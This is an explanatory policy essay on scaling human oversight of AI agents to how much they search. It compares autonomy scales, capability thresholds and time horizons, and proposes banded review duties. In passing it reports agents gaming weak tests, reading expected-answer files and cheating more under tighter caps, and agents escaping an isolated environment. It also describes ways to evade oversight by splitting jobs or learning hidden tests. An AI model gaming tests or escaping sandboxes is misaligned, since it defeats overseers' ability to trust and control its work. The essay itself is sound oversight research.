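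Carlsmith also distinguishes two reasons a search might leave out rogue plans. Most employees never consider embezzling money, and would reject the idea if they did. But a person without a conscience might fail to rob an elderly neighbour only because the idea never came up. An AI of this second kind would be safe only while it kept overlooking a plan it would want to carry out, and each increase in the breadth of its search would make it more likely to find one.

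Power-seeking requires these conditions, but some other bad results of a search do not. The lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench* required no interest in power or plan beyond the task. A broad search against a weak proxy is enough to produce a useless program, while an agent that takes over other people's computers must also be willing to go outside its task to reach its goal.

An overseer could test an agent's willingness to use a forbidden option separately from its ability to find one. To measure willingness, the overseer could put a forbidden option in plain view, such as a note containing an administrator's password, and count how often the agent uses the password. To measure the reach of the search, it could hide the same password and count how often the agent finds it with different search budgets, much as Roth and colleagues hid their answer file at different depths. If the agent leaves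 the visible password alone in hundreds of runs, the overseer has some reason to allow it a larger budget, but less reason if the agent can tell that the password is a test.

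## Autonomy levels and capability scores

An administrator's password is dangerous only if the agent that finds it can log in without asking anyone and is able to use the access. Companies already tie safeguards to both an agent's autonomy and its capabilities.

### Grading an agent by its user's role

Researchers have not agreed on a scale of autonomy, or even on a definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that OpenAI emphasizes independence in its definition, while Anthropic emphasizes the system's control over its own processes and tools.

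Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent by what its user still has to do. They argue that autonomy is a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. To illustrate this, they take one agent with a fixed model, set of tools and computer, and ask it to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. They then describe how it would work at each of five levels:

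| Level | User's role | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and leads the research |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan that the user can edit, then shares the work with the user, who can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and feedback |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, except when it needs a login or approval for an important step |
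| 5 | Observer | Works alone to the end, while the user can only read the logs or switch it off |

All three runs of the coding agent are at Level 4 if the agent can stop to ask for a missing password and at Level 5 if it can't. The level doesn't depend on the number of attempts, but a higher level can lead to more search. When a Level 5 agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying solutions until one works or it finds a way around, whereas at lower levels it would ask the user about some obstacles.

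The difference in risk between Level 4 and Level 5 agents can be smaller than a safety test suggests. Feng and colleagues imagine a test in which a Level 5 agent earns money on its own and a Level 4 agent fails. If the Level 4 agent needs only a simple approval to succeed, the two are about equally risky. This concern is realistic because users of Claude Code approve nearly all the prompts they see.

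Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. A tester would run the agent alone, then gradually add help from a user until it passed a set share of tasks. The least help it needed to pass would determine its level.

This test doesn't show whether an agent needs help because its developers designed it to ask or because it isn't good enough. It also makes the level depend on search. An agent that passes too few tasks in one attempt might pass enough if the tester let it retry, and its level would rise even though nobody had changed its permissions. Starting the same agent 1,000 times apparently wouldn't invalidate the certificate, although a new tool or environment would.

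### Separating autonomy from power and permission

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scale runs from A.0, for a system that can act only as the people in charge dictate, through five levels of increasing autonomy to A.5, for one that does everything without oversight. They grade a system's power to affect the world separately, from E.0 to E.5, and call this efficacy. It depends on how much the system can change its environment and on how much that environment matters to people. They rated four systems:

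| System | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | A.3 | E.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | E.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 |

The ratings depend on what counts as the task. AlphaGo gets only A.3 because people start and end its games and handle technical problems. It chooses every move itself, so if the task were playing a single game, it would arguably rate higher.

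The efficacy scale also fits software agents badly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish between simulated environments, environments that a system can influence only through people, and physical environments where it handles objects. An agent that deletes customer records does so without going through a person or handling an object, so it doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories. They describe the scale as a starting point that needs refinement.

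In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil give each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed level from A1 to A5. At A1, a person calls the agent for each small task. At A3, the agent carries out whole workflows under supervision, and at A5 it makes its own decisions within policies that people set in advance. The capability level limits how high the allowed level can be. If the risk is too high at that limit, reviewers choose a lower level, and if it is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

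One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Each of its agents is at C3, but together they can diagnose a gap and start a repair, so the whole system is at C4. It runs at A3, with a person approving important repairs, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is at C3 but may only give advice (A2), because installing the wrong equipment down a well is irreversible.

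Zheng and colleagues insist on rating the whole system. This matters for search too, because rating one run of the coding agent would miss what the company can get from 1,000 runs. ExxonMobil also limits the data-repair system's reasoning directly. Software caps the number of loops, and each component agent typically reasons for only three or four steps because language models become less reliable over longer chains.

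### Reading autonomy from the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, rate agents without running them. They read the code that connects a language model to its tools and look for particular settings. In AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for building agents, one setting determines whether an agent consults a person after every step, only to decide when to stop, or never. Another limits the number of rounds of interaction.

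Three researchers gave ten AutoGen applications a low, middle or high grade on each of five attributes. In the last column, 1 means the researchers agreed perfectly and 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce.

| Attribute | What earns the highest grade | Applications with that grade | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | It can reach the internet and the machine it runs on | 7 | 0.60 |
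| Orchestration | Its interactions have no set end | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | It never consults a person | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | It keeps no logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The main advantage of this method is that it works before the agent has done anything. But the researchers agreed least about actions, which probably matter most for harm. Developers can add their own tools to an application, and a reviewer then has to work out what those tools allow.

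The orchestration grade includes a very crude measure of search effort. An agent with no cap on its rounds gets the highest grade, and an agent limited to one round gets the lowest. Any other cap gets the middle grade, whether it is two rounds or two million. The grade could also miss repeated runs, because a script that starts the coding agent 1,000 times might be in a separate file that someone inspecting the agent's own code wouldn't see.

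Cihon and colleagues compare an agent that asks for approval only after trying several ways to find some information with one that asks after every mouse click. They think that deciding which is more autonomous might require a closer look at the actions before each request.

### How long agents work alone

An agent's code shows how autonomous it could be, but not how much autonomy people give it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models probably weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent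 more and given it harder tasks.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to monitoring the work, though experienced users may also have harder tasks that need more correction.

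Anthropic calls working time an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A more capable model can finish the same job sooner, and splitting the work among several agents at once also shortens the turn, while more ambitious tasks lengthen it. Working time is an especially poor measure of search when there are parallel runs. If the company starts its 1,000 runs at the same moment, the whole set takes only as long as the slowest run. By time alone, the days-long run would look extreme, while the 1,000 runs might look ordinary.

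The study also shows that autonomy and risk are only loosely connected. Claude rated almost a million individual actions by customers' agents for risk and autonomy, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Automatic checks of whether a computer system was working properly averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still eight in every 1,000, and an agent searching on live systems could take many thousands. These figures are rough, because a model produced the ratings and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also couldn't reliably tell which customer requests belonged to the same session, so it couldn't have counted how many attempts a customer's agent made at one task.

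### Osogami's limit on action sequences

Osogami proposes to limit how many actions an agent takes in a row on its own. A developer would give the regulator a list of the actions its agent may take, the longest sequence it may take alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Once experience shows that all sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, the agent may take *T*. At the limit, it can consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

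The rule assumes that one more action adds little risk to a sequence that is known to be safe. That is usually plausible, but not for an exploit that needs several steps. In the earlier example, a program became an exploit only after four separate changes. If each change is one action, tests of sequences with three changes would never produce that exploit, and the rule would then allow the fourth.

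The evidence would also take a long time to collect. An agent with 20 possible actions has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten actions and about 200 trillion of eleven. Even for a typical sequence of a given length, a developer would need about three million runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the risk was below one in a million. Osogami intends the rule to slow the growth of autonomy.

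Osogami suggests that regulators could apply the limit without counting steps that have negligible outside effects, such as generating a token or updating the agent's internal state. Suppose the coding agent spends a week in a sandbox, tries 100,000 versions of the database, and then installs the best one on the company's live system. If work in the sandbox doesn't count, the agent has taken one action, the same as an agent that installs its first draft, even though it had far more chances to find an exploit. If work in the sandbox does count, the limit would restrict the search where it can do the least damage.

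Leaving the sandbox out makes sense for Osogami's purpose, which is to prevent human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes, because a search can't cause either until something leaves the sandbox. But a single outward action, such as running a script, might do thousands of things. Osogami responds that each permitted action must be safe by itself under normal conditions, and that an agent whose actions are too open-ended to check isn't ready for use. Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected could run any code, so this condition would probably exclude them regardless of how many actions they took.

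When several agents work together, Osogami would count all their actions in a single graph of how those actions depend on one another. If a controller starts 1,000 runs and each run issues 50 commands, the graph could contain 50,000 actions. This version of the rule does register a wide search, if each command counts as an action. Osogami has no solution for agents that come to work together by chance, without a controller. The agents that discovered the message board in July 2026 were close to that case.

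### Capability thresholds

Capability thresholds concern what a model could do if somebody misused it or if it worked against its operators. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest on December 2. It has four thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons of known kinds.
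- A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this sort.
- A system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models can automate or dramatically speed up research in important fields, with current tests focusing on AI research.

Each threshold has its own protections. For known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous requests, exempt only trusted users from those filters, and guard the model against theft. But no test score automatically triggers a specific protection. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give specific details of the evaluations that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

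The original version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was firmer than the current one. It matched capability levels to required protections, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a page by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

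The sabotage threshold depends on access as well as ability. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. The same model could therefore exceed the threshold inside an AI company but not in a phone app. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) accordingly bases its case about sabotage on the models' covert abilities, their tendencies and the protections around them.

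One way to meet the research threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling of its overall rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If models normally improved as much in a year as a ninefold increase in resources would allow, a year at double the rate would match an 81-fold increase.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on the models it expected to build, and that a document from the day before had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause doesn't limit how much search customers do with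 existing models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to have safeguards ready before releasing a model that reached High, and also during development if a model reached Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defined "critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, with regular tests to detect when a model was getting close to one.

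Unlike a rule about search, these frameworks set thresholds based on what a model can do, regardless of how many attempts it makes in practice. One condition in Anthropic's policy comes close to such a rule because it depends on how the company uses a model rather than on a test score. Anthropic must include in its risk reports any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

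### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizon is one of the best-known capability scores. Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours.

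A five-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, and the model might finish the same task in 20 minutes. The horizon also comes from tests in which nobody steps in and mistakes have no real consequences. Anthropic warns against comparing the horizon directly with the 45 minutes or so that Claude Code's longest turns lasted.

The result also depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Suppose a model has a five-hour horizon and doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. If the model gets ten independent attempts and a perfect checker picks out any success, each attempt needs only a 6.7% chance of success for the model to have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts succeed at that rate on tasks about 14 times as long, so the horizon grows from five hours to about 70.

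This is close to a best case, because some tasks are beyond the model however often it tries, and many tasks have no perfect checker. Still, a company that tests a model with one attempt per task and then deploys it with 1,000 could seriously underestimate what it can do.

### Comparing the yardsticks in pairs

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, A.3. AlphaGo examines a huge number of continuations before it places a stone, whereas Claude with tools can do harm through a single command. AlphaGo would get stricter oversight under a rule based on search, and the two would get the same oversight under a rule based on autonomy levels. Only the efficacy rating shows that Claude needs more care.

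Measuring the amount of search can reveal a difference in risk that an autonomy level misses. The coding agent has the same autonomy level whether the company runs it once or runs it 1,000 times and keeps the best program, but the larger search is much more likely to deliver an exploit if exploits outscore honest work. The overseer can still learn from the autonomy level, but not from the number of runs, whether anybody could step in before the company installs the program.

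Two models can also have the same capability score after different amounts of search. Suppose one model completes a dangerous task in half of its single attempts, while another succeeds 6.7% of the time and so needs ten attempts to reach 50%. If the testers give the second model ten attempts, the scores are equal. But someone who tries only once is far more likely to succeed with the first model, and someone who can make 100 independent attempts and recognise a success has a 99.9% chance even with the second. The overseer therefore needs to know how many attempts a score allowed and how many a real user could make. Where success means passing weak tests, the second model's results may also deserve less trust, because weaker models had larger gaps in *SpecBench*.

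A capability score can show whether a system is able to produce a harmful result. A chess engine could search for a year and still be unable to break into a server, because it considers only chess moves. A skilled hacking model might break in on its first attempt.

Finally, suppose the company starts 1,000 runs in a sealed sandbox and another 1,000 with administrator access to its live customer database. Both groups use the same model and the same amount of search, so their capability scores are the same. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to delete the customer records, each group has a 63% chance of at least one attempt. But only an attempt on the live database would destroy the real records, because the sandbox holds a copy.

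Feng and colleagues' levels would not separate these two groups either, since the user has the same role in both. Cihon and colleagues would grade their environments differently, and a reviewer using ExxonMobil's method could allow the sandboxed runs more autonomy than the live ones. These last two methods can separate the groups because they consider access, which can't be determined by counting attempts or testing the model. An overseer can usually check access before a run starts by listing the files, accounts and networks the agent can reach. The list can still be wrong, as it was in July, when OpenAI's agents reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

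## How an oversight rule based on search could work

No law, standard or published company policy seems to make oversight stricter as an AI searches more, though a US state law or a company's internal rules might. Some EU rules come close. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A regulator could treat heavy search as part of the risk, but the article doesn't mention search.

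The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. Its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for developers of the most advanced models to run quick extra tests at "trigger points", with inference compute as one suggested trigger. It also calls for testers to adjust the computation they give a model, so that tests match the model's expected use and what people misusing it could do.

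But developers may choose other triggers, such as time or user access, and the risk tiers that determine safeguards depend mainly on what a model can do. The chapter also applies only to companies that develop models, so a company that starts 1,000 runs of somebody else's model has no duties under it. This leaves a gap, because a model below the training threshold can match the most advanced ones if it gets enough inference compute, as Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*.

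The Code's trigger leads to a test rather than directly to a restriction, and this feature is worth copying. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends training-compute thresholds on the same grounds, because regulators would test every model above the threshold but restrict only those with worrying results. A company could apply this to its coding agent by counting how much the agent searches, having someone verify the count, setting duties that depend on it and choosing who reviews the result. Any specific limits would be guesses for now, since no experiment has shown where they should be.

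### What to count

The rule first needs a unit for counting search, which could be the job. A job would include every attempt that can affect the same final choice or use another attempt's results, even if the attempts are made on different days or from different accounts. Within each job, the company would count scored candidates, adding one each time the system receives a score that can influence what it keeps or tries next. The 1,000 runs would count as at least 1,000. An assistant that handles 1,000 different invoices once each would not be searching, because its answers are not alternatives to one another.

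The company would also record tokens, which show how much work went into each candidate, along with the number of agents and the hours they ran. A thousand agents working for one hour and one agent working for 1,000 hours both use 1,000 agent-hours. But someone checking the logs every morning would see the single agent's work about 41 times before it finished, and might not see the thousand agents' work until they were done.

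The record would need a separate entry for sharing, including whether agents can read one another's messages or files. A run that starts from another run's files would carry over the earlier run's search total.

A search in which every possible candidate is harmless, such as a chess program's, would be exempt whatever its size.

### Who can verify the count

The company that runs the agent knows the goal, the scoring rule and which attempts belong together. The supplier that sells access to the model sees tokens, requests and accounts. If the company rents processors and runs the model itself, the cloud provider sees who rented them and for how long, but usually not what they were used for.

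Ansari reviewed twenty mechanisms for governing AI while it is in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Fifteen already have a commercial basis, according to May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four companies report the tokens used in each request, can separate reasoning from the visible answer, and tie requests to a customer's account.

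None of the twenty mechanisms counts candidates or identifies which requests belong to the same search. A supplier can mistake 1,000 attempts at one database for 1,000 unrelated tasks. The company would have to declare how many attempts it made, and the supplier could compare that number with the tokens it billed. If a typical attempt uses 200,000 tokens, 1,000 attempts should use about 200 million. If the bill showed 2 billion, either the attempts were much longer than usual or the company left out about 9,000 of them.

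Anthropic and Google already add cryptographic signatures to parts of a model's reasoning or its tool use, which makes later tampering detectable. Ansari rates this the most robust of the twenty mechanisms, but valid signatures on 900 runs can't show that there were no others. Stronger verification is further away. Proof that a particular model ran inside protected hardware is about two or three years from routine use in these services, by Ansari's estimate. Certificates that tie each output to its input and model would take five to ten years of research. Neither would count the candidates that a search rejected.

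How well the mechanisms work also depends on who is trying to evade them. Ansari considers thirteen of the twenty adequate against a user with few resources, three against a very capable user, and none against a state that runs models on its own machines. These are one researcher's judgments, and a second person independently checked only a sample of the readiness ratings.

Very large searches are probably easier to trace than modest ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that heavy inference may require cloud infrastructure, where regulators could demand identity checks. But a modest search using a downloaded open-weight model on private hardware would leave no record with any supplier.

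### What a larger count triggers

A simple version of the rule could have three bands:

| Scored candidates in a job | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Keep ordinary logs |
| 11 to 1,000 | Keep every candidate's score, and test the winner in ways the search has not seen |
| More than 1,000 | Also tell a named person before the start, monitor the agents as they work, and have someone independent review the winner |

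A job would move up one band if its later attempts used the results of earlier ones, because a guided search can find an exploit in far fewer attempts than a blind one. The 1,000 independent runs would be in the middle band, while a days-long run that tests 400 versions would be in the top band despite its lower count. An ordinary coding session in which the agent tests and corrects its program five times would also be in the middle band, where software could handle most of the duties.

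For guided searches in the top band, monitoring would include measuring the exploit rate again during the run. If the rate had jumped, the company would stop the search or change the score.

None of these duties limits what the agent may access or change, and the number of candidates shouldn't determine those limits. An agent that can delete customer records needs limits on its permissions even if it makes only one attempt. The company would set permissions first, then use the search bands to decide how much extra checking to do.

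### Reviewing the winner

The amount of checking has to increase with the amount of search. Engineers could probably understand any one of the agent's programs given enough time, but part of the problem is the number of programs. If a careful review takes four hours, reviewing all 1,000 would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one engineer's work. Reviewing only the winning program would take four hours, but that program is also the most likely to have benefited from a weakness in the tests.

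A larger search needs a better review. Suppose that one run in 10,000 produces an exploit, that exploits outscore honest work, and that the company will accept a 1% chance of installing one. A single run meets this target without any review. With 1,000 runs, the highest-scoring program is an exploit 9.5% of the time, so the reviewer may miss at most about one exploit in ten. With 10,000 runs, the figure is 63%, and the reviewer may miss only about one in 63. If the company makes its search ten times larger without improving the review, its oversight becomes weaker relative to the task.

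This calculation assumes that all exploits are equally easy to spot. A larger search could produce exploits that are harder to spot if the features that raise the test score, such as tidy output, also reassure the reviewer.

Reviews also cause delays. A four-hour review is no problem for a program that goes live next week. But an agent that needs one before each of 50 actions on a live system would spend 200 hours waiting, so the company would be tempted to shorten the reviews. The company could avoid this by letting the agent work on a copy of the system and reviewing all the changes together.

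The reviewer should not be anyone whose deadline depends on the result, or the person who wrote the visible tests, who may overlook the same problems again. Ansari draws a similar lesson from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies. The reviewer also needs access to some of the rejected programs. If 30 of the 1,000 programs read the file of expected answers, the company should know, even if the winning program didn't cheat.

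Hidden tests lose their value if the agent can learn from them during its search. If the reviewer rejects the winner and sends back a list of failures, and the agent continues until the reviewer accepts something, the reviewer's tests become part of the proxy. If the review catches 95% of exploits and the agent submits 20 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. The company should also count submissions to the reviewer and replace the hidden tests after a few rejections.

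### Four systems compared

Four imaginary systems show how this rule differs from the alternatives:

- **The payments assistant** reads each invoice, answers once and pays the bill. It asks a person only about payments over $5,000.
- **The proof search** uses 10,000 agents that can exchange messages inside a sealed environment. An exact checker tests their proofs, and people redirect them as they work.
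- **The coding agent** does a tree search over 500 programs in a sandbox and keeps the one that passes the most visible tests. It asks for help only when it needs a login.
- **The long-running assistant** works for weeks with a manager's email, files and company credit card, and tries a few options at each step. The manager can only read the logs or switch it off.

Suppose that the proof search has the most capable model, followed by the long-running assistant, the coding agent and the payments assistant. The combined rule first ranks systems by the harm an attempt could do with its permissions. Between systems without live access, it ranks higher the one whose search is more likely to select a bad result. In the table, 1 means the strictest oversight:

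| System | Search effort | Autonomy level | Capability score | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments assistant | 4 | 2= | 4 | 2 |
| Proof search | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Coding agent | 2 | 2= | 3 | 3 |
| Long-running assistant | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The payments assistant ranks last on both search effort and capability, because it makes one attempt with a weak model. But its mistakes cost money immediately. If it handles 1,000 invoices a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, it makes about one wrong payment a day. It needs a spending limit, a list of approved recipients and spot checks, regardless of how much it searches.

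The proof search ranks first on search effort and capability but last under the combined rule. The checker rejects faulty proofs, so the result needs little review beyond confirming that the agents proved the right statement. However, the low ranking depends on the environment staying sealed. With open internet access, the system would rank at or near the top. OpenAI also had thousands of capable agents that could exchange messages when its isolation failed in July 2026. The capability score should therefore determine how strong the isolation has to be and how closely people watch it.

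Search effort is most informative about the coding agent. The agent has the same autonomy level as the payments assistant, since both work alone and ask a person only in certain cases, and its capability score is unremarkable. Neither measure shows that the agent chose its program from 500 candidates because it passed the visible tests. Because the program was selected this way, the company needs other tests before installing it.

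The long-running assistant ranks third in search effort because it compares only a few options at a time. It still gets the strictest oversight under the combined rule, because it can send emails and spend money for weeks before anyone steps in. Its total search also grows as it works, so the company should update that total daily.

In this table, the autonomy level comes closest to the combined rule, partly because the systems with live access happen to be the ones people supervise least. Giving the proof search internet access would not change its autonomy level, since people would still direct it the same way.

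### Splitting the job or hiding it in training

To avoid the top band, a customer could split 5,000 attempts among ten accounts. This is a violation if the rule defines a job by its purpose, but someone still has to detect it. Suppliers could look for accounts with the same payment details or nearly identical prompts, much as banks look for suspicious transactions. Ansari considers money-laundering controls the closest existing model, since banks in more than 200 jurisdictions must identify customers and report suspicious activity. Those controls work across borders only because governments built international bodies to coordinate them, and nothing similar exists for AI use.

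Such monitoring also reduces privacy. Ansari writes that checking individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. For the database, the loss of privacy seems out of proportion to the risk. A company that applies the rule to itself can avoid most of this problem because it already knows which runs belong together. However, a team with a deadline may still be tempted to undercount.

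Moving search into training is harder to deal with, because an agent trained on the winning programs from a large search can produce similar ones in one attempt. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that EU guidelines require developers to count computation spent on generating artificial training data toward their training totals. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to changes in a model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies.

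This keeps the earlier search on record but doesn't show what the agent learned from it. The search rule therefore also needs to require developers to remeasure the exploit rate of single attempts whenever they train a model on results that a search selected. A company that buys access to a finished model can't see this history and would have to run the test itself.

### Careful work and falling costs

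A rule that adds duties as the search count rises could discourage useful checking. If every test result counts, a team could stay in a lower band by having its agent test less, and the agent would then deliver code with more bugs. Low effort also led to more unusable results in *AI4AI-Bench*.

The rule could exclude reasoning that receives no outside score from the candidate count but keep it in the token record. A model that thinks for a long time before giving one answer would then not have a high count. An agent that repeatedly tests and repairs its program still would, and probably should, because repeated testing is also how an agent learns to satisfy the tests without doing the job. Making the lower bands very easy to comply with is a better protection, because a team then gains little by testing less. Wide bands also help, since one extra test rarely moves a job into a higher band.

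Fixed limits would also go out of date. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two. If the whole saving came from cheaper attempts, a budget that now buys 1,000 of them would buy about 169,000 in two years. A limit of 1,000 candidates would then put many ordinary jobs in the top band, while a limit in dollars would let much larger searches through.

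Some of the fall comes from better models that need fewer attempts or tokens, so a fixed count becomes too lenient as each attempt achieves more. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training thresholds have the same weakness, because developers gradually need less computation to reach the same capability. A threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they expected its duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the EU's training threshold within a few years.

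Regulators could review the limits every year or make them relative. Erben and colleagues suggest using training thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A supplier could similarly flag the largest 1% of searches, but it would still flag only 1% if all searches became more dangerous.

For independent attempts, the company could instead base the limit on risk, estimated as the number of attempts times the exploit rate per attempt. If it wants to keep this risk to at most 1%, an agent that produces one exploit in 10,000 programs may make 100 attempts, and one that produces one in 100,000 may make 1,000. Falling costs wouldn't make this limit obsolete, but the company would have to measure very low exploit rates, which takes a huge number of test runs. Most companies would probably have to use rough bands and revise them often.

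### Limiting search or watching it

A cap works well when every attempt can do damage, because reviewing the winning program afterward can't undo that damage. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs on a live customer database, a cap of ten runs would cut the chance that any of them tries to delete the records from 63% to 1%.

In a sandbox, the choice is less clear. With an exploit rate of one in 10,000, cutting the search from 1,000 runs to 100 lowers the chance that the winner is an exploit from 9.5% to 1%. A review that catches nine exploits in ten lowers it by almost the same amount without a cap. On an easy task, the cap does little harm, because the best of 100 honest programs is nearly as good as the best of 1,000. But if only one honest attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of at least one success, while 100 runs have less than 10%. The company would then do better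 to keep the large search and pay for the review. It could also choose at random from the best programs, as a quantilizer does, if enough of them are good.

Suppliers' existing limits mostly control speed. In the documentation Ansari reviewed, Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute and its highest allows up to 10 million. If the company's 1,000 runs read 200 million tokens in total, they would take at least 4.6 days at the lower limit and 20 minutes at the higher one. The lower limit doesn't change the exploit rate, but it gives people several days to notice a problem.

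Caps can also make agents behave worse. When Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle, the agents cheated more. A coding agent about to run out of attempts on an impossible task might also cheat, so it should have a permitted way to report that it can't finish.

Monitoring a large search keeps its benefits but depends on someone acting on what they see. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff let a flagged run continue. A company could reduce this risk by deciding before a run starts what will halt it, such as any attempt to leave the sandbox or a second agent opening the file of expected answers. Software could then pause the run automatically, and the team would need approval from someone outside the project to restart it.
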